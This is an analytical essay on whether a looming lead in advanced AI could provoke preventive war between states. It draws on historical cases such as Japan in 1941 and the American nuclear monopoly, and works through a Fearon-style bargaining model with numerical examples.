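# Windows of Opportunity and the AI Lead: Would the Conditions for Preventive War Hold?

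## What a window is and when states are said to act on one

Preventive war is war that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Historians have found this reasoning in conflicts going back almost three thousand years, and political scientists have tried to work out when leaders act on it. The race to build advanced AI now raises the question of whether one country would attack another that was about to gain a large lead in AI.

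In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. One of its nine recommendations is that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building human-level AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that the options Stokes discusses range from physical sabotage and cyberattack to military strikes on data centres. Stokes asks officials to rehearse the decision but does not urge a strike. Still, a government that rehearses this decision needs some idea of what has pushed other governments towards attack.

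### Windows, and two reasons to attack early

Scholars call the period before a state's decline a window. A *window of opportunity* is a period in which a state has a military advantage that it expects to lose. A *window of vulnerability* is a period in which a state is exposed, or expects to become exposed, to a stronger rival. The political scientist Van Evera points out in *Causes of War* (1999) that one window can be both if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness. Japan's leaders thought they were in that position in 1941. Their navy was briefly superior in the Pacific, but American shipbuilding would end that between 1942 and 1944, and an American embargo would leave Japan without oil within two years.

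With AI, both the front-runner (the state or company that is ahead) and the rival (the state that fears its lead) could face a window. A rival that can defend itself today, but expects the front-runner's AI to change that, has a reason to act while it still can. The front-runner also has a reason to act if it expects the rival to catch up.

An attack made for such reasons is *preventive*, meaning that it is intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A *preemptive* attack is made out of fear that the rival is about to attack. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) treats Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive, because Israel wanted to stop Iraq from crossing the nuclear threshold. Israel's attack in June 1967 was preemptive. Its leaders feared an imminent Arab attack and believed that whoever struck first would gain a great deal. Striking first did give Israel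 a large advantage, as it destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft on the first day and lost 19 of its own 197.

Real decisions often mix the two motives. According to Van Evera, Israel also struck in 1967 because Arab armies were gathering on its borders and each day of delay would have increased its losses in a war, which is preventive reasoning on a scale of days. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better warning of an attack can calm a state that fears a surprise, but not one that fears where the balance of power will stand in five years.

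Levy reserves the term preventive war for military force and treats covert action as an alternative to it. This distinction is hard to maintain for AI, because malware that wrecks a data centre may achieve the same result as a missile. The wider term *preventive attack* includes sabotage and destructive cyberattack as well as bombing.

### Better now than later

The logic of prevention, in Levy's phrase, is "better now than later". Leaders who reason this way see the alternative to war today as a worse war in a few years, or the concessions needed to avoid it. The quarrel between the two states matters less than which of them is gaining strength. General Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued in July 1914 that Germany would never again have as good a chance, because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies. Japan's naval chief of staff, Admiral Nagano, told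 colleagues in September 1941 that Japan still had a chance of winning but was growing weaker while its enemy grew stronger.

Leaders can act on a window by ordering an attack or by running risks they would otherwise refuse. Germany's chancellor in 1914, Bethmann-Hollweg, did not think the window large enough to justify choosing war against Russia, France and Britain, but Van Evera argues that he thought it large enough to justify smashing Serbia at the risk of such a war. Windows also cut diplomacy short, because the declining state wants a settlement before it loses bargaining power. An AI crisis could therefore turn violent even if no leader had initially decided on preventive war.

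War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is called the *commitment problem*.

Suppose two states of equal strength dispute a stretch of sea, and some division of it would leave each better off than a war would. Suppose also that one of them will be far stronger in five years. It may sincerely offer to respect today's division for good, but in five years it will be able to demand more, and the other state will have no way to hold it to its word. Both states know this now. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short lesson on the subject, describes the declining state's choice as one between a costly but advantageous war today and a peaceful but disadvantageous settlement tomorrow. If tomorrow's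 settlement looks bad enough, war today can be the better choice, even if neither side has misunderstood anything.

Van Evera finds this reasoning among Japan's leaders in 1941, who doubted the value of any agreement with the United States because they expected Washington to break it once Japan had weakened. An agreement that froze the balance of power would solve this problem, but diplomats usually cannot control the forces that shift power. A country about to gain a large AI lead would also struggle to make a believable promise. It could pledge never to use its systems to coerce anyone, but its rival would have to consider whether it would keep that pledge once it had the lead. The formal bargaining model addresses how large a shift in power has to be before war becomes the better choice.

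### Five conditions

States that expect to lose power do not always attack. Levy collects scholars' hypotheses about what else must be true for them to do so, and sorts these by what a state stands to lose by waiting and what it stands to lose by acting.

The incentive to attack rather than wait grows with the size of the expected power shift, and it is stronger when leaders expect the shift to be permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's gains would be temporary, which Levy regards as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement. A fast shift may also strengthen the incentive, because leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise judge by how fast it is rising, and because they have less time to rearm, find allies or seek an accommodation. Even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it carries the rival over an important military threshold, of which acquiring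 nuclear weapons is the clearest example. The incentive also rises if leaders expect the rival to use its strength for war or threats, and falls if they have other ways of making themselves secure. Levy adds that preventive war is more likely when there are two great powers than when there are several, partly because a declining state among several can find allies more easily.

When leaders consider acting, they weigh their odds of winning now and the losses they would suffer. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". For a limited strike, Levy identifies four factors: how likely the target is to respond, how much harm its response would do, how likely the strike is to do real damage, and how long the target would need to rebuild. A strike that sets the target back only a few years may not be worth the risk. Domestic politics also affects the decision. Democracies are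 probably more reluctant than other states, though Levy rejects the claim that they never fight preventive wars, and any leader who waits can leave the consequences to a successor.

Van Evera argues that war in general is more likely when states are falsely optimistic about its outcome, when the first side to mobilise or attack gains an advantage, when relative power fluctuates sharply, when resources are cumulative (holding some makes it easier to seize or protect others), and when conquest is easy.

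RAND, an American research organisation, made the first attempt to fit such ideas closely to AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) builds a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. Together, the three bodies of work yield five conditions.

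| Condition | Van Evera | Levy | Burdette and Demelash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large and measurable power shift | Sharp changes in relative power | Size, speed and permanence of the shift; a threshold crossed | Characteristics of the expected shift |
| An advantage from moving first | Advantage to the side that mobilises or attacks first | Chance that a strike does lasting damage; time to rebuild | Effectiveness of preventive strategies |
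| Confident leaders | False optimism about the outcome | Expected odds of winning now | No separate variable |
| Low expected costs | Underestimated costs; easy conquest | Expected costs, including the target's response | Costs of preventive strategies |
| Expected hostility | Windows are less dangerous where conflicts of interest are few | Expectation that the rival will exploit its strength | Perceived inevitability of conflict or of excessive demands |

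The fit is loose in places, since none of the three lists has measurability as a separate item. But all three depend on what leaders expect, and leaders need some evidence of a shift before they can fear it. Levy notes that technological breakthroughs can cause a sudden rise in a state's military strength that standard statistical indicators of power miss.

"Moving first" also has two meanings that writers on AI easily confuse. A *first-strike advantage* is what a state gains by attacking before its rival attacks or grows stronger. A *first-developer advantage* is what a state gains by reaching a given level of AI before others. A large first-developer advantage makes the power shift bigger and so gives a rival more to fear, but it does not make an attack on the front-runner more likely to succeed.

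Confidence in winning is the most doubtful of the five conditions, because leaders may also attack when every alternative looks worse. Levy cites psychological evidence that people take greater risks when they face losses. His example is Japan's attack in 1941, a gamble by leaders who saw a bleak future and shrinking opportunities.

The conditions make an attack more or less likely, but no known combination of them makes one certain. Levy describes the field as more a collection of separate hypotheses than a developed theory, and he can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause.

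### The AI lead and the two claims about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. The boundary may be hard to see, even from inside, and CNAS allows that AGI's arrival could be neither distinct nor observable.

In late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. AI now also speeds up AI research. Stokes wrote about an American response to a Chinese lead, but China currently has more reason to fear falling behind.

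Van Evera concludes that real windows are few and seldom large, but a lead in AGI might be an exception. The shift in power could be large, fast and permanent, and might even bring a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce every rival, including nuclear powers. The RAND researchers, as Clark quotes them, think preventive attack is most likely where leaders believe in "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first developer's advantage to last. Van Evera also holds that imagined windows are common and have the same effects as real ones, so leaders could act on these expectations even if AGI never met them. But if leaders expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces, they may think they have time to catch up.

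The other claim is that states have usually held back. Britain did not fight the United States when it was overtaken at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack to keep the Soviet Union, and then China, from getting nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash themselves judge the absolute probability of a war over AGI to be low. Van Evera, however, counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of real or imagined windows. Those wars are compatible with states usually holding back. He did not test whether war has been more common across history where windows were larger or more numerous, because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. His cases are good evidence of how a window can lead to war, but not of how often one does.

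## Why most states have held back

Historians called many wars preventive, but until the 1980s few scholars asked whether windows of opportunity cause wars. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow took up the question in his 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* Van Evera places Lebow among those who doubt that windows are very dangerous.

Lebow's choice of cases limits what they can show. Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that Lebow mostly compared states that had a favourable military balance and paid less attention to whether they feared losing it. A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead has no reason to hurry, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state that expects to be overtaken would act.

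Lebow later compiled a data set of wars since 1648. In *The Past and Future of War*, he summarises the results, which suggest that great and rising powers have seldom fought mainly for security or material gain, and far more often for standing. He found no support for the theory that wars come from one power overtaking another.

Some historians hold nearly the opposite view. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and Paul Schroeder considers preventive wars a normal tool of statecraft. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a preventive war. Van Evera found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, but he thinks only about ten needed a window, real or imagined, to start. The oldest is the war between Athens and Sparta. The nine since 1756 are the Seven Years' War, the American Civil War, Japan's war with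 Russia in 1904, the First World War, Germany's war of 1939, the Soviet attack on Finland that year, Japan's attack in 1941, the clash between China and the United States in Korea, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956.

These wars also had other causes, as Levy would expect. In 1956 Israel feared the arms that Egypt was buying from Czechoslovakia, but it also had a rare chance to fight alongside Britain and France.

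Most states that launched preventive wars would have done better to wait. Van Evera thinks Germany had no real window of opportunity in 1914, and that Japan's in 1941 was large but still too small to make an attack worthwhile. He names only three preventive wars that benefited the attacker: Japan's in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991. However, this poor record cannot by itself explain why most states have held back, because the leaders who attacked did not expect to fail.

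### The American lead in nuclear weapons

The closest parallel to a monopoly on advanced AI is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. American planners expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb within a few years.

Several prominent people thought the United States should wage a preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the argument. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found similar views inside the armed forces. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped assess the bombing of Japan, wrote a classified memo advocating a preventive war with atomic weapons. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country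 redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House and marked that recommendation for President Truman's attention.

Officials who publicly argued for preventive war failed to win the government's support. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview that year, and the Air Force's chief of staff relieved him of his post.

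Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking the memoirs as a guide to the thinking of the time, because Truman read the later idea of deterrence back into years when planners were mainly concerned with winning a war. But Gentile agrees that Americans held strongly to the ideal of never striking first, which helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason for restraint. Another reason was the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler had, which made waiting look safer.

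The military prospects were poor as well. American studies found that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, which the Joint Chiefs had commissioned, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it.

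American leaders therefore had both moral and military reasons not to start a preventive war, and it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone. The atomic monopoly also fell some way short of a decisive advantage. If they had believed that one short campaign would end the Soviet threat for good, they would have found the moral objection harder to uphold.

A second window opened after the Soviet Union got the bomb. The Korean War and a secret State Department study of the Soviet threat set off the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. Defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Officials expected the resulting superiority to fade, and some wanted to use it while it lasted. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most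 favourable moment. The following June the Joint Chiefs urged the government to press its demands on the Soviet Union while the United States still had atomic superiority.

The United States did not attack, but it became more willing to risk war. In 1950 and 1951 it planned only a mild response to a Soviet attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned to respond with general war. It had also intended to stay out of Indochina, but now planned to strike the Chinese mainland if China intervened there. Soviet policy grew more cautious over the same years.

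Van Evera accepts that the absence of a preventive war counts against window theory, and offers several explanations. American leaders expected their superiority to fade into parity, which would not leave them exposed. Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in 1953. War also looked costly, and allies would have disapproved. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) claims more broadly that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe. Eisenhower's question shows that a president could still consider attacking.

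This history covers only one side of a possible AI crisis. The United States was the front-runner, deciding whether to attack a rival that was catching up. A rival that thinks the front-runner is about to gain a permanent lead is in a position closer to Japan's in 1941.

### When waiting looked worse: Japan and China

The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial power in 1941, so Japan's decision to attack makes sense only given what its leaders thought would happen if they waited. They expected their navy to lose its brief superiority and then run out of oil, and they believed the United States would go to war with them later anyway. General Tojo, the prime minister, feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it sat tight.

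The opportunity was also unusually good. Germany had overrun France and the Netherlands and was fighting Britain, so their Asian colonies had little protection. The United States had moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic, and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had tied down Soviet forces.

Japan was likely to suffer terrible losses in a war with the United States, so an expectation of light losses does not explain why it attacked when the United States in 1954 did not. The larger difference was in what each country expected from peace. American leaders expected parity with a rival whose behaviour was improving, while Japanese leaders expected to be helpless against an enemy they thought would attack.

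Japan also faced a deadline. In October 1941 the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study, and a week later two ministers had to ask for one extra day to think. The top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Van Evera thinks the war might never have happened if peace had lasted until the spring of 1942, because by then the German victory Japan was counting on looked doubtful.

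Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, argues that deadlines of this kind explain why some shifts in power lead to war and others do not. Leaders are most likely to attack when they believe they have limited time to use an opportunity, and he thinks this pressure strongly influences them for about three years at most. One of his examples is the first President Bush, who feared in 1990 that support for a war against Iraq would fade. When General Powell proposed containing Iraq with sanctions, Bush doubted there was time for it politically.

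In *Windows and War*, Christensen makes the related argument that Beijing has tended to use force when its leaders saw a window of opportunity closing or a window of vulnerability opening, even against stronger opponents. Korea in 1950 fits this pattern. The American-led forces' position improved as they advanced towards the Chinese border. By late November China had secretly moved 300,000 troops into North Korea, even though the opposing forces had superior firepower and the United States had atomic bombs while China had none.

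The Korean case can be read in other ways. Van Evera treats China's attack mainly as an example of first-strike advantage, because surprise was so valuable. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, also said in October that a settlement was possible if the Americans pulled back. Even so, China attacked a nuclear-armed opponent when its leaders thought waiting would leave them worse off. That history is relevant to AI because China is now behind.

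### A shift that looked temporary: Britain and France

Britain and France had a window of opportunity against Germany and did not use it. In 1933 they spent about twice as much on defence as Germany did. Germany overtook them in 1935, and by 1937 it was spending about twice as much as the two combined. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, neither country went to war to drive them out.

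British leaders had some reason to expect Germany's gains to be temporary. Britain and France together had about 17 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 1929 and Germany had about 11 percent, so they could expect to outproduce Germany once they had fully rearmed. A state that expects to recover its position has a reason to wait, even if it is losing ground now. A state that is behind in AI could hold back for the same reason, as long as it thinks it can catch up.

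The political scientist Scott Silverstone offers another explanation for 1936. He argues that British and French leaders feared a preventive war would divide their publics and leave a peace that others saw as illegitimate, so even victory would not make them secure. Levy finds the argument important but says it needs further testing.

Hitler made it easier for other states to wait by hiding his aims. In May 1933 he said his government's one great task was to secure peace. His propaganda minister, Goebbels, later remarked that France should have attacked while Germany was weak, and that Germany had got through this "danger zone" by keeping its opponents uncertain. Other states therefore held back in the 1930s partly because they misjudged Germany's aims, and war still came three years after the Rhineland crisis.

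### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Leaders can order a strike on a single facility without choosing a full war. Levy suggests that such limited attacks may be more common because leaders don't have to believe that war is inevitable to order them. Israel struck Iraq's reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007. The United States debated striking North Korea's facilities in 1994 but did not.

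*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked a nuclear programme, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. It finds this was more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought in Korea and have divergent interests today, so the first two conditions would hold whichever was ahead in AI. The third would hold only if China was ahead and therefore the potential target.

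In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later spoke of up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

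Even the longer estimate is the kind of short delay that Levy doubts is worth the risk. Two governments took the risk anyway, which suggests that leaders will sometimes attack to gain a delay. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre might resemble these attacks in scale, but it would hit a nuclear-armed country.

### How the count changes with the cases

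It is hard to say how often states hold back, because historians can list wars fairly easily, but nobody has a complete list of the windows of opportunity that leaders noticed and did not act on.

Counts of preventive wars can err in both directions. The Office of Net Assessment's study argues that people tend to forget preventive wars because they do not want to dignify dictators by attributing their wars to fear, or to admit that democracies plan to start wars. Scholars who call such wars rare may therefore be missing some. But Levy notes that a government may present a war of conquest as a preventive one, and not all of Van Evera's nine wars are preventive attacks. In 1756 and in Finland in 1939, the window did much of its harm by cutting negotiations short.

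The unused windows are even harder to count. The American nuclear lead from 1945 to 1954 could be one window, two if the monopoly and the later build-up are separate, or even ten if each year in which a president might have attacked counts as one.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Levy and Van Evera discuss at least five windows that states did not use: Britain's as the United States overtook it, Britain and France's in the 1930s, and America's before the first Soviet atomic bomb, before the first Chinese one, and from 1952 to 1954. The table compares these with the nine wars, then repeats the comparison with a different definition.

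| What counts as a window | Led to war | Did not | Share leading to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine wars and the five unused windows | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Only those where both sides already had nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| The nine wars, and one unused window for every year since 1756 | 9 | about 270 | about 3% |

None of these figures is a usable estimate of the risk. The first leaves out every window that scholars have not thought worth discussing, and the last assumes a number that nobody has measured. The middle figure is the most relevant to the United States and China but rests on a single case. Levy cites another scholar, Richard Betts, who judged that the likelihood of preventive war has been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age. That judgement covers decades in which no state expected to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

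Even a low rate of preventive war would be dangerous. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) calculated that the 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense account for 86 percent of battle deaths over the past two centuries. He argues that wars over shifting power are unusually likely to be long and intense, because the declining state will not settle until it has dealt with the decline it fears.

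### Which causes of restraint might apply to AI

The causes of restraint are a better guide to AI than how often states have held back, because we can ask whether each cause would still apply.

| Cause of restraint | Where it operated | Would it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| War looked costly and unlikely to settle the matter | United States, 1945–1954 | Likely, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Sabotage may look cheaper. |
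| There were other ways to become secure | British rearmament in the 1930s | Likely at first. A rival can invest in its own AI while it still has time. |
| Leaders expected the shift to be temporary | Britain, mid-1930s | Uncertain. The current gap is some months, but AI that speeds up AI research could widen it. |
| The rival did not seem bent on war | United States, after Stalin's death | Uncertain. It depends on relations between the two countries when the lead appears. |
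| Leaders thought attacking first was wrong, or feared disapproval | United States, 1945–1954; Britain and France, 1936 | Uncertain. The evidence comes from democracies, and secret sabotage would attract less disapproval. |
| There was no pressing deadline | United States, 1952–1954, in contrast to Japan | Uncertain. Leaders may not know when AGI will arrive, but they could act on a forecast. |
| Leaders expected parity, not helplessness | United States, 1952–1954 | Unlikely if the rival believes that the lead would be decisive. |
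| The rising state hid its aims | Germany, 1933–1935 | Unlikely. Leading AI companies openly say that they want to build AGI, though they can hide how close they are. |

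## When a power shift is large enough to fight over

The contrast between Japan in 1941 and the United States in 1954 suggests that a state's decision depends partly on how much power it expects to lose. The bargaining model of war can be used to work out how large the loss must be before attacking becomes the better choice. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this model has displaced older theories in widely used textbooks, and trace it to a series of articles by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Two of these deal directly with shifts in power: Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

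### The model step by step

Two states, one rising and one declining, divide a good such as territory or influence, worth 1 in total each period. Both states value the future a little less than the present, and the *discount factor* δ measures by how much. If δ is 0.9, next period's good is worth 0.9 today, the good in the period after that is worth 0.81, and so on. The good over all periods is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, today.

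The declining state can go to war in any period, and whoever wins keeps the whole good from then on. The declining state's chance of winning is p now and q after the shift, and its losses from fighting are c. A war today is worth 10p − c to it, or 6 − c if p is 0.6.

If the declining state waits, its chance of winning drops to q next period and stays there. The rising state then demands as much as it can without provoking a war, leaving the declining state only what that state could get by fighting, which is now 10q − c. If this is negative, the declining state would rather give up the good than fight, so it ends up with nothing.

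To prevent an attack today, the rising state can offer at most all of today's good, which is worth 1. The commitment problem means that it cannot credibly promise a larger share later on, so waiting is worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × (10q − c, or zero if that is negative)

The declining state attacks if 10p − c is larger than this.

In Fearon's general form of the condition, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and C is the declining state's cost of war. Roughly, it attacks if its expected decline is too large relative to the cost of fighting. The formula holds only while the rising state's later demand, p₂ + C(1 − δ), is no larger than the whole good, because beyond that point the rising state is already taking everything.

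### Four cases

In all four cases, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now.

| Chance of winning after the shift | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Attacks |
| 0.55 | 2 | 4 | 4.15 | Waits |
| 0.2 | c | 6 − c | 1, if c is at least 2 | Attacks only if c is below 5 |
| 0.2, with a further loss of 10 | c | 6 − c | −8, if it never fights | Attacks if c is below 14 |

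Suppose that war costs 2 and the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2. A later war would then be worth 2 − 2 = 0 to it, so the rising state could take the whole good. The declining state attacks now because war brings it 4 and waiting brings only 1. A permanent even split would give each state 5, which is more than either expects from war, since the rising state has only a 0.4 chance of winning 10. They fight because the rising state cannot commit to keeping that split.

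If the chance of winning falls only to 0.55, a later war would be worth 3.5. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or 4.15, so the declining state waits. It fights if its chance of winning would fall below about 0.53, which is a surprisingly small decline.

The threshold is so low mainly because Fearon assumes that the rising state makes all the demands, and so keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. Powell calls this saving the *bargaining surplus*. He finds that the rising state cannot prevent war even by giving up the surplus if the shift in power in a single period is larger than the surplus.

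Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the good. By fighting today, the declining state could expect 4.8 and the rising state 3.2, which leaves a surplus of 2 to share if they avoid war. If the rising state's chance of winning then jumps from 0.4 to 0.8, it could expect 6.4 by fighting next period, worth 5.76 today. This gain of 2.56 exceeds the surplus, so the declining state attacks today. If the rising state's chance goes up only to 0.45, the gain is 0.04 and peace holds. With these numbers, the declining state attacks only if it expects its own chance of winning to fall below about 0.28.

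The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 came in three equal steps, one per period, waiting would be worth about 5.3, while war would still be worth only 4.8. A sudden breakthrough in AI could therefore be more dangerous than steady progress to the same level.

### What the declining state fears

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears that its rival will attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but controlling much of the world's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over it.

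Fearon sees the same problem in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to tolerate it. The promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Like Levy, Fearon thinks such fears made war more likely but did not cause it alone.

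### When a larger shift stops adding pressure

With a war cost of 2, a fall to 0.2 already leaves the declining state with nothing after the shift. A fall to 0.1 or to zero would give it no stronger reason to attack, because the most it can lose is the good in dispute.

Even a declining state that expects to lose the whole good attacks only if its losses from fighting would be less than 5, half of what is at stake. For either the United States or China, the losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed half the value of anything they now dispute. On this reasoning, even a complete loss of bargaining power would not justify starting one.

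The result changes if losing power puts the declining state's survival at risk. Suppose the rising state could impose a further loss of 10, by overthrowing the government or subjugating the country, and could not credibly promise to refrain. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10), or −8. War is worth 6 − c, so the declining state attacks whenever the cost is below 14, even if the war costs more than the entire good is worth.

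The claim that AI could make windows unusually stark is strongest on this point. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, treat explosive growth and decisive military advantages together, but in the model the two differ in importance. Explosive growth would let the front-runner win more disputes, but only until its rival had nothing left to concede. A decisive military advantage could threaten things that were never in dispute.

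The limit of 14 favors the case for war because it assumes that a state which fights and loses avoids the further loss. If defeat brought the same loss, the limit would drop to 10. The limit of 14 also assumes that the rising state would certainly do its worst. If the declining state thought this had only a 50% chance of happening, waiting would be worth −3.5 and the limit would drop from 14 to 9.5. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, considers such uncertainty more realistic than confidence that America would "trample" them. It argues that, given this uncertainty, reassurance might keep their fears below the level at which they would attack.

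Expected hostility matters more when survival is at stake. Any rising state, hostile or not, gains from taking more of a disputed good. But it may gain little from destroying or subjugating its rival, so the rival has to judge whether the rising state would want to.

### The application to superintelligence

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy applied Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or undermine other countries' second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons they could still use to retaliate after an attack.

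States today have some reason to keep treaties, because breaking them can mean losing trade and military cooperation. Delaney argues that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. Its rivals would depend on its goodwill to remain sovereign, and might prefer war. But if a country with superintelligence could guarantee that it would not use the technology against them and would share the wealth it created, they would probably much prefer that to a nuclear war.

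By contrast, Fearon doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a "discontinuous leap in classical military advantage", because a nuclear-armed state could still destroy some of an invader's cities. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

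In terms of the model, Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed rival would keep enough bargaining power to protect its vital interests, while Delaney thinks it might lose even that. They disagree more about what AI could do to nuclear forces than about how bargaining works. Fearon also warns against assuming that AGI would have unlimited powers. If it could do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. The model is vulnerable to the same kind of assumption, because a large enough assumed loss can justify any war, however destructive.

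### Testing the assumptions

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears all of its losses from war. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may gain from a war while the population bears the losses, but he sets such cases aside even though he thinks they are very important in practice. Powell shows how such cases can produce a war that neither state as a whole would choose.

Suppose a ruling faction keeps 80 percent of its country's resources while it holds power and 20 percent if it loses power. The country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of a disputed territory. If peace gives the faction an even chance of staying in power and victory would raise that to 90 percent, the faction will prefer peace only if its country gets at least 71 percent of the territory. The other state would fight rather than give up more than 68 percent, so the two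 countries go to war even though the balance of power between them has not changed. Lake and Wan describe leaders' separate incentives as an active area of research and see doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to the theory.

Another assumption is that both states know how large the shift will be and when it will come. Doubt lowers the pressure to attack, but perhaps less than one would expect. If war costs 2 and the shift would cut the chance of winning to 0.2, a one-in-six chance of the shift makes attacking as good as waiting. Real leaders, however, may ignore the possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely.

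The model also leaves out allies. An ally that raised the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.55 would be enough to make it wait. The target's allies can also make an attacker hesitate. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered the invasion of Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He invaded a week later anyway, after failing to split Britain from Poland. Allies can also improve a state's odds of winning now, which makes an attack more tempting. Allies would offer little protection against a decisive advantage.

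Finally, the declining state in Fearon's model can only attack now or accept worse terms later. Real governments have more choices, some of which involve force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening preventive sabotage. Such a threat might help because, in Fearon's model, a declining state that could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in would not lose bargaining power and would have no need to attack now. But a state would probably lose far less through sabotage than through war, so having that option could make the use of force more likely even if it made full-scale war less likely.

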